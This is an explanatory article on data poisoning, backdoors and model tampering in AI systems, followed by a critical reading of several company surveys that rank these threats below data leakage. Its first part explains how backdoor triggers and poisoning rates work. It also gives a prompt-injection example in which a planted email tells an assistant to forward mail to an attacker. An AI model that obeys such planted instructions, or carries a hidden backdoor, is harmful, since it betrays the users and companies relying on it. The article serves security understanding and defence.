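# Data poisoning and model tampering as security threats to deployed AI systems, and why companies rank them below data leakage

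## What data poisoning and model tampering are

In data poisoning, an attacker slips chosen text, images or records into an AI system's training data to create a flaw in the trained system. In model tampering, the attacker instead changes the finished model, the file that holds it, or the software that loads with it. Both attacks violate *integrity*, the property that a system and its data are as their owner intended. In company surveys from 2025 and 2026, both rank below *leakage*, in which sensitive data reaches people who should not have it.

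Whether it makes sense to rank these threats below data leakage depends a good deal on who can access which part of a system, and a system usually involves several organisations.

### Who builds the system, and who can change it

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. The assistant would be built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Training adjusts the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, until it is good at predicting text. The insurer will almost certainly not train a model from scratch. A small number of general-purpose models now serve a great many applications. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that different organisations often handle the data collection, the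 training, the deployment and the application.

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer gathers text, mostly from the public web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more than anyone can read. The developer chooses the sources, filters and training code, but strangers wrote the data, and anyone who can publish a web page or add to a public dataset can change a small part of what the model learns. The insurer cannot change anything at this stage and will rarely know what data was used.

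In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model further on much smaller, chosen datasets to prepare it for use. Some people write examples of good answers, others compare answers, and the model learns from their preferences. These writers and raters can influence the result, as can ordinary users if the developer trains on their feedback. The insurer may fine-tune the model again on its own records, such as old support conversations. Its employees and contractors can then change the training data, and so can its customers, whose messages are part of those conversations.

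If the insurer uses a model through an online service, the weights stay on the developer's machines and the insurer has to trust them. If it uses an open model, it downloads the weights as a file, usually from a public repository. One such repository, Hugging Face, hosts over 100,000 datasets, and its four most popular models have been downloaded more than 250 million times, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who controls the account that publishes a model, or who persuades people to download an altered copy, can change the whole model without adding any training data. The outside datasets, models, code packages and services that a system uses make up its *supply chain*.

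Finally, the insurer's engineers connect the model to other software. They write its standing instructions, called the system prompt. They often add *retrieval*, in which software finds documents relevant to a customer's question and places them in the model's input, so that the answer can draw on this year's policy terms without any retraining. Anyone who can write to the document store can change what the model reads, and if the software searches the web, so can anyone with a website. The engineers may also connect tools that let the model send email or run code, and whoever makes a tool controls its code. A system that repeatedly acts and takes in the result is an *agent*.

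### Where leakage, poisoning and tampering fit

Security specialists classify harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code defines confidentiality as keeping to authorised limits on who may see information, integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability as timely and reliable access to information. A NIST practice guide describes data integrity more simply, as the property that nobody has altered the data without authorisation.

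Data leakage is a failure of confidentiality and can happen without an attacker, as when an employee pastes a contract into a public chatbot or an assistant with access to too many documents reveals someone's salary. Data poisoning and model tampering are failures of integrity, and they are deliberate. An accidental error in a training set may do just as much damage, but it is a quality problem, and no adversary will adapt when the company fixes it.

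This classification is complicated partly because researchers who study attacks on machine learning often define "integrity" more narrowly than the statute does. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use the term only for attacks that get past a system without disrupting its normal operation, and they class attacks that spoil the system for its legitimate users as availability violations. By that definition, poisoning that ruins a filter for everybody is an availability attack, even though the attacker altered data, which is an integrity breach under the statute.

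The other reason, which bears directly on the surveys, is that an attack on integrity can end in leakage. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning, which plants a hidden behaviour in a model, both as an integrity attack and as a way to compromise privacy in generative systems. If the insurer's assistant had learned to hand over customer records whenever a message contained a secret phrase, the insurer would discover a leak and might well record it as one. A list that ranks leakage against poisoning and tampering therefore compares an outcome with its possible causes, and these categories can overlap.

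### A spam filter, with numbers

Poisoning is easiest to see in a system far simpler than a language model, such as the email filter SpamBayes. SpamBayes counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses the counts to give the word a spam score. It then compares a message's overall score with two thresholds and labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure (*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, 2020). Anyone who can alter the counts can therefore change how the filter labels mail.

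Suppose a spam filter is trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The word "lottery" appears in 100 of the spam messages (10%) and 1 of the legitimate ones (0.1%), so its presence favours spam by 100 to 1. An attacker then adds 99 messages containing the word to the training data, labelled as legitimate. Now 100 of the 1,099 legitimate messages contain it, or about 9.1%, so its presence favours spam by only about 1.1 to 1. If the filter assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and judges by this word alone, its estimate of the chance that a message containing "lottery" is spam falls from 99% to 52%. The attacker did this without changing the filter's code, by supplying 99 of the 2,099 training messages, a *poisoning rate* (the poisoned share of all training data) of just under 5%.

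A real filter weighs many words at once, so neutralising one would seldom be enough. The attacker also needs to get those 99 messages filed as legitimate, for instance through accounts whose owners repeatedly mark them "not spam".

The opposite attack, which makes legitimate mail look like spam, avoids that difficulty. The attacker sends junk containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words, and the recipients correctly mark it as spam. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 200 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 1,000 spam messages, a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of legitimate mail. After 100 of these junk messages, the word occurs in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, or 10%, and the ratio falls to 2 to 1. The same happens to every other word in the junk messages, and legitimate mail starts going to the spam folder. Huang and colleagues attacked SpamBayes along these lines in 2011.

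The research also began with spam filters. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could get it past a filter. This kind of attack, now called evasion, alters the messages but not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2008 and backdoors in image classifiers in 2017.

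### What a poisoner can aim for

The dictionary attack makes the filter worse on everybody's mail. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, and it is the crudest form of poisoning. An attacker who only mislabels training examples may need to poison a large percentage of the data to degrade the whole system, and the damage usually shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

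Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a small number of inputs the attacker has picked in advance and leaves the rest roughly as they were. In a language model, the target might be questions about one company or one medicine. Overall accuracy would hardly change, and Vassilev and colleagues consider this type of poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. The attacker often cannot choose the labels on the poisoned data. Someone who wants a malware detector to fail, for example, can submit files to a platform that collects suspicious software, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process will label them. Attacks that work under this restriction are called *clean-label* because each poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human checker.

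A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the *trigger*. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in *BadNets* (2017), using image classifiers. They first trained a network to read handwritten digits correctly unless a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. They then trained one on photographs of US traffic signs. It reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, which could make it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. After they retrained this network to recognise Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

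Gu and colleagues explain why this works by describing two networks, one that classifies the sign and one that detects only the sticker, joined by a last layer that lets the sticker detector override the classifier. An attacker normally cannot add a second network, because the customer specifies the design. But a large network has enough capacity to do both jobs, and training it on a mixture of clean examples and stickered, mislabelled ones produces weights that do both.

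They also define what the attacker must achieve. Let *P(x)* be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let *l(x)* be the label the attacker wants for *x*. The model must reach at least the accuracy *a\** that the customer demands on a held-out set of examples, and it must output *l(x)* for every *x* with *P(x)* = 1. A customer who tests the model on ordinary data checks only the first requirement. That data contains no triggers, so a model with a backdoor can get the same score as one without.

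Researchers report two numbers for a backdoor. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and *clean performance* is how well the model does on all other inputs. Fendley and colleagues add *efficiency*, which relates the attack's effect to the amount of data the attacker must poison. The poisoning rate, the share of training data that is poisoned, can mislead because it doesn't show how many documents were poisoned. In 2025, researchers planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes with the same number of documents, 250.

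Early attacks on language models used as triggers meaningless strings such as "cf", which nobody types by accident. Other attacks use a feature of the text, such as its syntax, which is harder to spot by searching for odd words. A backdoor attacker normally has to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to get the trigger into an input. However, Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that skip the second step, because inputs that people would send anyway set off the poisoned behaviour. In practice, these attacks differ little from targeted poisoning.

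### Tampering, and the cases in between

Model tampering happens after a model is finished. An attacker with access can edit the weights, replace the model file, or hide code in the file or in a software library that loads it. Editing the weights changes the model's answers, much as poisoning does. Hidden code runs on the company's own computers and can do anything other malware could do there, including copying data out.

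Published work does not always distinguish the terms consistently. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Fendley and colleagues use it for attacks that change the training procedure and deliver a finished, poisoned model to the victim, and they complain that "poisoning" alone has come to have several meanings. The attack in the traffic-sign experiment is hard to classify. Its cause is data poisoning by a dishonest trainer, but the customer receives only the finished model and never sees the data. Inspecting datasets would therefore not help the customer, whose main concern is the supplier, as it is with tampering.

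### Why prompt injection is a different attack

*Prompt injection* is easy to confuse with poisoning because both can arrive in an innocent-looking document. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in a single stream of text, so an attacker can put instructions inside the material. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. In one of their examples, an assistant built into an email program processes a message containing instructions to forward certain emails to the attacker.

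Prompt injection affects one session and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the next user's input contains no planted instructions, the model responds normally. A poisoned model, by contrast, carries its flaw into every session, though a backdoor may stay hidden until its trigger appears.

Retrieval makes this distinction less clear, because a page planted in the insurer's document store stays there and can affect every session in which the software looks it up. Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as prompt injection, and they cite an attack in which a single crafted document was enough to steer a system's output. The attack does not change the model, so deleting the page ends it. But if the insurer later fine-tunes its model on the contents of the same store, the page becomes training data, and deleting it afterwards does not undo its effect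 on the model.

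## What company surveys asked and how they ranked the risks

Five recent surveys asked managers which AI risks worried them or which AI incidents they expected. Data leakage ranked first whenever it was one of the possible answers. Most options about poisoning, tampering or the supply chain drew between a tenth and a third of respondents.

These percentages are hard to compare because each survey had its own list of answers and its own limit on how many a respondent could choose. The limit alone can change a result. Suppose 100 managers all consider leakage their greatest risk and poisoning their second greatest. Poisoning gets 0% if each manager may name only one risk, but 100%, the same as leakage, if each may name two.

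### Who answered, and what they could choose

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* has the largest sample. Darktrace, which sells security software, worked with AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 cybersecurity staff online in October and November 2025. The respondents came from 14 countries and organisations with at least 500 employees, and most held leadership roles.

These respondents picked their top concerns about AI use from eight options. Exposure of sensitive data came first at 61%, followed by potential violations of data security and privacy (56%), misuse of AI tools (51%), software vulnerabilities in those tools (49%) and unauthorised access to them (39%). Model integrity risks, with poisoning and adversarial attacks given as examples, came sixth at 34%. Supply chain risks in AI components (23%) and "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without company approval (19%),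 came last. The shares add up to 332%, so respondents chose more than three concerns on average.

The 34% figure probably overstates concern about poisoning, because "adversarial" usually also covers evasion, which doesn't alter the model. The leakage figure is an average across countries with different concerns. In the US, the UK and Brazil, more than 70% of respondents were concerned about exposure of sensitive data, while those in Italy and the United Arab Emirates worried more about breaking regulations.

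Microsoft's *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security* separates security leaders at companies that develop or customise generative AI applications from those at companies that only use them. Leaders in the first group chose from 15 options. Data leakage and theft ranked first at 60%, followed by inappropriate use of personal data at 50%. Malicious models, the option closest to model tampering, ranked seventh at 32%. Supply chain vulnerability got 27% and training data poisoning 23%, just ahead of insecure plug-ins and adversarial prompts at 22% each. The shares add up to 469%, so the average respondent chose nearly five options.

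The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing, ran two of the surveys. Google paid for one and helped write its questionnaire, which 300 IT and security professionals answered online in the summer of 2025. The alliance's press release on the results, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), gives 52% for data exposure, 16% for regulatory compliance, 12% for compromise of model integrity and 10% for data poisoning.

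It is unclear how many concerns these respondents could name. The four figures add up to 90%, which would fit a single choice. But Security Boulevard's *CSA Study* (2025) puts compliance at 50% and data exposure at 53%, which total more than 100%, so some people must have named both. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* also places compliance close behind data exposure. If respondents had only one choice, the 10% for poisoning leaves out anyone who considered it the second most serious danger. If they had several, nine in ten didn't name poisoning even though they could have.

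The Cloud Security Alliance's survey of financial institutions had a clearer design. *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) reports responses collected between 15 January and 1 March 2026 from 340 professionals, over a third of them from banks and credit unions. Each named what they considered the three greatest security risks in using AI. Anjuna commissioned the survey. It sells confidential computing, which protects data inside isolated hardware while a program works on it.

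Among respondents, 61% chose leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history and similar routes. Excessive permissions for AI agents and tools came next at 33%. The option covering data poisoning and other integrity attacks on training pipelines got 10%, the same as supply chain risk from AI providers. The option covering tampering with models' calls to tools and threats to the protocol connecting them got 9%. Respondents could choose up to three risks, and the published shares add up to 281%, so most must have used all three choices. The 10% is therefore fairly strong evidence that respondents ranked poisoning below other risks.

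The remaining survey, Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025), originally came from Acuvity, a smaller AI security company. It covers 275 senior managers at US enterprises, who answered online in August and September 2025. When asked which AI incidents were most likely to affect their organisation in the next 12 months, respondents most often chose data leakage through generative AI tools (50%), followed by shadow AI (49%) and insider threats that AI makes worse (41%). Model poisoning, dataset contamination and malicious components each received between 20% and 38%. The chart is labelled "select one only", but its shares add up to 301%, so respondents evidently chose about three each.

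| Survey and question | Sponsor and respondents | Choices | Leakage | Poisoning, tampering, supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace: top concerns about AI use | Darktrace; 1,540 security staff in 14 countries | 8 options, 3.3 chosen on average | 61% | Model integrity 34%; supply chain 23% |
| Microsoft: top concerns of companies building generative AI | Microsoft; security leaders | 15 options, 4.7 chosen on average | 60% | Malicious models 32%; supply chain 27%; training data poisoning 23% |
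| Microsoft: top concerns of companies using generative AI | Microsoft; security leaders | 12 options, 5.0 chosen on average | 63% | No poisoning option |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2025: top security concern | Google; 300 IT and security staff | Number unclear | 52% | Model integrity 12%; data poisoning 10% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026: greatest AI risks | Anjuna; 340 financial-sector professionals | Three | 61% | Data poisoning 10%; AI suppliers 10% |
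| Acuvity, now Proofpoint: most likely incidents | Acuvity; 275 US senior managers | 9 options, 3.0 chosen on average | 50% | Three options, each between 20% and 38% |
| Acuvity, now Proofpoint: area least prepared to address | As above | One | No such option | Dataset integrity 13%; model provenance 12% |
| Acuvity, now Proofpoint: area needing most new investment | As above | One | No such option | Supply chain 31% |

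### What the lists left out

Respondents can rank only the risks a survey lists, and the lists behind three of these rows omit relevant ones. Microsoft's published list for companies that use generative AI has no option for poisoning or malicious models. Its 12 entries include leakage (63%), sensitive data reaching employees who should not see it (60%) and inappropriate use of personal data (55%). The nearest entry to a supply chain attack is risky or insecure plug-ins, at 39%. An insurer that runs a customer assistant on someone else's model would belong in this group, so Microsoft's figures don't show how such a company ranks poisoning.

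Acuvity's question about preparedness has the opposite gap, because leakage was not an option. Respondents named the one area of AI security their organisation was least prepared to address. The most common choice was runtime security, meaning protection while the system is in use (27%), followed by shadow AI and regulatory compliance (23% each), dataset integrity (13%) and model provenance (12%). *Provenance* is a checkable record of where a model or dataset came from and whether it has changed since.

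The 13% and 12% are answers to the question about preparedness. They are easy to misread as votes on the most vulnerable phase of an AI system's life, because the press release from Acuvity (2025) prints them in the same item as the 38% who named runtime as that phase. A manager can consider dataset integrity a grave danger and still feel less prepared for something else, and someone who had never thought about poisoned data would be unlikely to pick it. The two figures are therefore poor evidence about how worried companies are.

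When the same managers named the area that would need the most new investment, 31% chose the supply chain, the largest share for any area. This looks inconsistent with a low ranking for integrity, but the breadth of the term partly explains it. In Acuvity's report, the AI supply chain covers models, datasets, agents, plug-ins, connections to outside services and the AI features inside purchased software. A manager worried about what customer data those features send to a supplier would choose the same option as one worried about a tampered model.

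The same managers' answers to another question support this reading. When asked which part of the supply chain posed the greatest risk, 31% chose data sources and embeddings, 29% chose outside services and AI features in purchased software, and only 13% chose model sourcing and provenance. (Embeddings are the lists of numbers that retrieval software uses to find relevant documents.) However, "data sources" could mean either poisoned sources or sources that leak data.

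The financial survey shows that answers about supplier risk can depend on whether the question is about cloud infrastructure or AI. When respondents named the three greatest security risks to their cloud infrastructure, third-party risk and supply chain attacks came first, at 55%. When they did the same for AI, 10% chose supply chain risk from AI providers. They may trust their AI providers more than their other suppliers, or they may have already counted AI providers among their cloud suppliers. The AI list also included more data risks, and respondents could still choose only three.

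### The interviews in which poisoning came first

Poisoning ranked first in one ranking of attacks on AI systems. Siva Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building machine learning models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They asked which of 11 attacks would affect the organisation most, allowing one answer.

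Poisoning got 10 votes. Model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model, got 6. Model inversion, which recovers private information about the training data from a model's outputs, got 4, as did backdoored models. Membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, got 3, and adversarial examples, the crafted inputs used in evasion, got 2. Nobody voted for attacks on the machine learning supply chain. The votes total 29, one more than the number of organisations.

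The study covered only deliberate attacks on machine learning, so its list left out accidental leaks, such as an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. Poisoning ranked first among the attacks listed, but the interviews don't show whether companies would have ranked it above everyday leakage. A security analyst at one organisation ranked attacks on machine learning below more familiar threats, saying, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

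Poisoning's lead also depends partly on how the list divides up the attacks. Poisoning and backdoors together received 14 votes, while the three confidentiality attacks, which extract a model or information about its data, received 13. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, even though poisoning had the most votes.

Still, the list may not fully explain the result. Sixteen of the 28 organisations built their models with standard machine learning toolkits and two built theirs from scratch, so most of them handled training themselves. The other 10 relied on machine learning services from a supplier. Companies that train their own models have a direct reason to worry about training data, while those that rent models may well expect the supplier to deal with it. One interview respondent expected the service provider to supply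 robust algorithms. No survey here tests this explanation, but if many companies have moved from training models to renting them since 2020, concern about poisoning could have fallen without anyone deciding that the attack had become less dangerous.

The sample is too small to be strong evidence. None of the 28 organisations were startups, ten were in cybersecurity, and most were based in the United States or Europe. Only 5 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The interviewers suspected that poisoning ranked first partly because respondents remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when it explained its worry about inappropriate recommendations.

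### The World Economic Forum's reversal

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) seems to show that concern about generative AI shifted from attacks to data leaks within a year. In the 2025 edition, 47% of respondents named the advancement of adversarial capabilities as their top concern, and 22% named data leaks. In the 2026 edition, 34% named data leaks and 29% named adversarial capabilities.

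The Forum uses "adversarial capabilities" to mean criminals' use of AI to make their attacks faster, larger and more precise, in what it describes as an arms race with defenders. Fraudulent emails written by a chatbot would count even if their target had never used AI. Researchers use a similar term, "adversarial machine learning", for attacks on models, but the Forum's category is different, so its results don't show that fear of poisoning had collapsed.

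The figures therefore compare what outsiders might do with AI against what a company's own use of AI might expose. Concern has moved towards the company's own systems, which is how the Forum presents the change. Poisoning and tampering, if anything, also belong with the risks to those systems. But neither option names them, so the reversal cannot show whether worry about them rose or fell.

### Does splitting integrity into several options explain its low place?

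When a survey lists several integrity risks, respondents who worry about integrity may split their choices among them, so each risk looks less of a concern than integrity as a whole. The share who chose at least one of these risks can't be calculated from the published shares, but it must lie between the largest of them and their sum.

Suppose a share *a* of respondents chose one option and a share *b* chose another. The share who chose at least one is smallest when everyone who chose the less popular option also chose the more popular one, which makes it the larger of *a* and *b*. It is largest when as few people as possible chose both, which makes it *a* + *b*, or 100% if the sum is higher. The same reasoning works for three or more options.

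In Darktrace's survey, 34% of respondents chose model integrity and 23% chose the supply chain, so between 34% and 57% chose at least one. Even combined, they rank below exposure of sensitive data (61%). Adding software vulnerabilities in AI tools (49%) to the group could change the order, but a flaw in a program is different from someone altering it.

The ranges are lower still in the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys. In the 2025 survey, between 12% and 22% of respondents chose compromise of model integrity, data poisoning or both, while 52% chose data exposure. Among financial institutions, between 10% and 29% chose at least one of the options on poisoning, AI suppliers and tampering with tool calls, while 61% chose leakage.

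In Microsoft's survey of companies building generative AI, however, combining the integrity risks could change the order. Of the respondents, 32% chose malicious models, 27% chose supply chain vulnerability and 23% chose training data poisoning. Depending on how much these choices overlapped, between 32% and 82% chose at least one, compared with 60% for leakage. If the choices were statistically independent, the figure would be about 62%. People who worry about poisoned data probably also tend to worry about malicious models, which would lower it. The result is therefore compatible with either a small lead for integrity risks or a large lead for leakage.

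Combining only the integrity options gives integrity several chances to be chosen and leakage only one, because the surveys split leakage across several options too. Developers in Microsoft's survey could choose inappropriate use of personal data (50%) as well as leakage. Between 60% and 100% of respondents chose at least one of the two, or 80% if the choices were independent. Darktrace listed violations of data security and privacy (56%) separately from exposure of sensitive data. If the choices were independent, about 83% of respondents chose at least one of these two data options, against 49% for the two integrity options. The financial survey had further data options for theft through retrieval software (27%), disclosure through a model's behaviour (23%) and exposure of passwords and keys (19%).

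Acuvity's survey best supports the splitting explanation. In its question about likely incidents, the shares for the three integrity options add up to at least 66%, so more people could have chosen at least one of them than the 50% who chose data leakage. The question about preparedness allowed only one answer, so its shares can be added without counting anyone twice. Dataset integrity and model provenance together have 25%, which would move them from the bottom of the list to second place, two points behind runtime security and two ahead of shadow AI and compliance. Each of those gaps is five or six of the 275 respondents.

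Splitting explains some of the gap between leakage and integrity, and in two of the surveys it could conceivably explain all of it. It cannot explain the ranking in Darktrace's survey or in the two by the Cloud Security Alliance.

### What a share of worried managers can show

Even a perfectly designed list would measure how many people put a risk among their top concerns, not the size of the risk, which depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Suppose an insurer expects a small leak every year, at a cost of $100,000, and a poisoned model once in 50 years, at a cost of $10 million. Its expected yearly loss from poisoning is $200,000, twice that from leakage. Its security manager might still reasonably name leakage as the top concern, because a leak is the problem they expect to deal with this year.

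Most of the questions were about top concerns or greatest risks, which left respondents to weigh likelihood against harm themselves. Two were more specific. The managers Acuvity surveyed judged which incidents were *most likely* in the next 12 months, and leakage ranked first. The 28 organisations interviewed in 2020 judged which attack would *affect them most*, and poisoning ranked first. The lists of risks, the years and the respondents also differed, so the wording may not be the only reason for the different results. But we would expect these results if managers saw poisoning as rare but serious and leakage as common.

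A low share can also mean that people feel they have a risk under control. In the financial survey, only 9% of respondents named ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, among their top three cloud risks. It was much more prominent in 2023. The report warns against reading this drop as a fall in attacks, and cites a finding that 65% of IT professionals in financial services reported a ransomware attack in 2024. It suggests that firms now treat ransomware as a known and managed risk. This explanation is harder to apply to poisoning, because in the 2020 interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

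The figures also depend on what respondents know. Managers notice a leak when a customer complains or a regulator writes, but a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy scores unchanged. Their answers therefore reflect what they have seen and read about as well as what threatens them. None of the samples was random. The Cloud Security Alliance recruited its financial-sector respondents through its members, a working group, partner organisations and industry events, and says its results indicate direction but lack statistical precision. The same caution seems fair for all the surveys. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 61% against 10%, but a gap of a few points between two integrity options means very little.

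### Who paid for the surveys

Darktrace, Microsoft, Acuvity, Google and Anjuna all sell security products. The World Economic Forum does not, but its survey has no option for poisoning. A vendor benefits when a survey shows that companies are anxious, especially about something its product addresses. Acuvity sells tools that enforce rules while AI is in use, and its headline findings include runtime as both the most vulnerable phase and the area where companies are least prepared. The financial survey's report calls confidential computing, which Anjuna sells, a promising way to protect AI systems, and lists an Anjuna collaborator among its contributors.

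The sponsors' commercial interests are a reason to be cautious about the advice published with the survey results, but they don't push the ranking of poisoning in one direction, because low scores can support different sales pitches. In its release, Acuvity takes the low scores for dataset integrity and model provenance as a sign that security work before deployment is aimed at the wrong place. The release on the survey that Google funded presents the low scores for model integrity and poisoning as a sign that companies are neglecting threats specific to AI.

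Sponsors probably have more influence through the questions than through the answers. Google helped write the questionnaire it paid for. A vendor that thinks of AI security mainly as data protection will tend to list several kinds of data loss but only one entry for everything that can go wrong with a model, and respondents can't add risks that are missing from the list.

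## Why security managers put leakage first

A manager can accept that poisoning works and still rank leakage above it. Employees leak data with no attacker involved, the law sets a deadline for reporting leaks, and the company already pays for tools to prevent them. Someone else usually controls the data that trained the company's AI model. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and their strength depends a good deal on the kind of company.

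### What practitioners name without a list

Fixed lists of answers shaped the results of the company surveys, so it helps to know what people name without a list. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people, most of whom worked with machine learning in companies. Before mentioning any attack, they asked respondents to name the most pressing security challenges in their AI systems. They sorted the replies by theme, counting each reply under every theme it raised.

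Respondents mentioned data 52 times and ordinary security, such as user access or flaws in open-source software, 35 times. They mentioned attacks on machine learning itself 21 times, naming poisoning in seven of those mentions, evasion in three and model theft in one. They also mentioned organisational problems, such as convincing colleagues that a risk exists, 20 times, privacy 16 times and general difficulties with machine learning 10 times. One respondent explained that traditional attacks apply to AI too and "still seem to be most prevalent".

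Of the 52 mentions of data, Grosse and colleagues coded only 11 as data leaks. Another 17 were little more than the phrase "data security", which could refer to privacy, data quality or even poisoning. Even allowing for this vagueness, few people thought of poisoning unprompted.

Respondents took poisoning more seriously once the questionnaire described it. They rated how relevant several attacks were to their work, and poisoning got the highest average, ahead of evasion and both attacks that extract information from a model. The order of the attacks may have raised its score, because poisoning was the first one described to everyone and Grosse and colleagues suspect that people tired as they went on. Even so, the result fits the Microsoft interviews of 2020, in which poisoning topped a list of attacks.

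Poisoning now seems to come to mind more easily, at least among people whose job is handling attacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is a study of staff in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for intrusions. The researchers' prepared list of risks had no separate entry for attacks on AI models, but many participants raised prompt injection and data poisoning themselves and expressed strong concern. They also considered the impact of data leakage high, because their work involves patient records, financial transactions and customers' logs.

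### Leaks that need no attacker

In early 2026, news outlets reported that a US government official had put internal documents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency into a public AI service. Akamai stresses in its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* that nobody had attacked the agency. The official was trying to do routine analysis. The documents were not classified, but they were never meant to leave the government's systems.

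Akamai estimated how often employees could make the same mistake using data from LayerX, a company it had bought whose platform monitors AI use at client companies. Of the workplace AI conversations on the platform, 47% went through employees' personal accounts and 53% through corporate ones. But 14.4% of the corporate conversations ran on personal subscriptions that employees had opened with their work email addresses. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside company-managed licences, where companies can't easily check what the provider keeps or whether it trains on the text.

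These percentages measure opportunities for leakage. A conversation in a personal account counts the same whether it contains a customer list or a request for a recipe. The client companies had all installed monitoring software, so they may differ from companies that haven't. Akamai sells the product that produced the data.

A manager can act on the records. The average user had 36 conversations, half of all users had 12 or fewer, and the busiest 5% had at least 144. A company could start by talking to that 5%. Similar records for poisoning are hard to imagine, since a poisoned document looks much like any other.

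Other figures come from asking security staff what has gone wrong. Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity professionals for its *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026*, which the security company Netskope distributes. Of the respondents, 39% said they had experienced an AI-related "near miss" involving unintended exposure of sensitive data, 51% said they had not, and 10% didn't know.

The 39% figure is less reliable than it looks. The question was about near misses that made respondents fundamentally reconsider their approach to security, yet one possible answer was that they'd had such a near miss and changed nothing. A near miss may also mean that no data got out. The figure could be too low, though, because only 6% of respondents said they could see all AI activity in their organisation. At least 45% of the sample therefore answered "no" without being able to see everything, and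 may have had near misses they didn't know about.

Companies can count the opportunities for leakage quite precisely, and they can count some of the near misses, but they still have a poor idea of how much sensitive data has leaked.

### What the law requires after a leak

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, an organisation has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A supplier that processes data for a company must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. If an insurer's employee pastes a customer's medical claim into a personal chatbot account, the insurer may have three days to work out what happened and notify the regulator.

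No such deadline applies to a poisoned model unless personal data is involved. The regulation's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration, so the insurer might well have to report an attack that changed real customers' records in a training set. An attacker who added invented records, or planted a few hundred web pages in the training data of a model the insurer later bought, would not have altered anyone's personal data. The insurer could therefore discover a backdoor in its claims assistant and not have to report it under this law until it exposed a customer's data.

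The EU's AI Act fills only part of this gap. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the authorities. An insurer that rents such a model has no duty under the article and no right to receive the developer's report.

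A security problem also normally has to cause harm before anyone reports it as an incident. Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard way of describing AI security incidents, which the European standards body ETSI has adopted as the basis for its own. They define an incident as an event in which somebody affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and this led to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of people's rights. They would record a backdoor that nobody has triggered separately, as a vulnerability.

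Legal duties give managers a sound reason to worry about leakage, since a company can be punished for missing a deadline. Practitioners in the 2022 survey also had the law in mind, with six of their 16 mentions of privacy concerning compliance with legislation. Twenty-one said an attack that reveals who is in the training data mattered to them because it would cause a data breach. This was the most common reason they gave for any attack.

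But the law reflects what legislators decided to regulate in 2016, which may not match how much each threat harms customers. If a tampered assistant rejects a customer's valid claim, that customer could be worse off than one whose email address leaked. The duty to notify also makes leaks more visible, because every notice gives managers, journalists and survey respondents a case to remember, while a company that finds a poisoned model can usually fix it without telling anyone.

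### The controls companies already own

Companies have spent decades limiting who can open which files, encrypting data and monitoring what leaves the network. *Data loss prevention* software does this monitoring by scanning emails, uploads and pasted text for patterns such as credit card numbers and blocking any that match. A manager who names leakage as the top risk can propose extending tools that the company has already bought and its staff know how to run.

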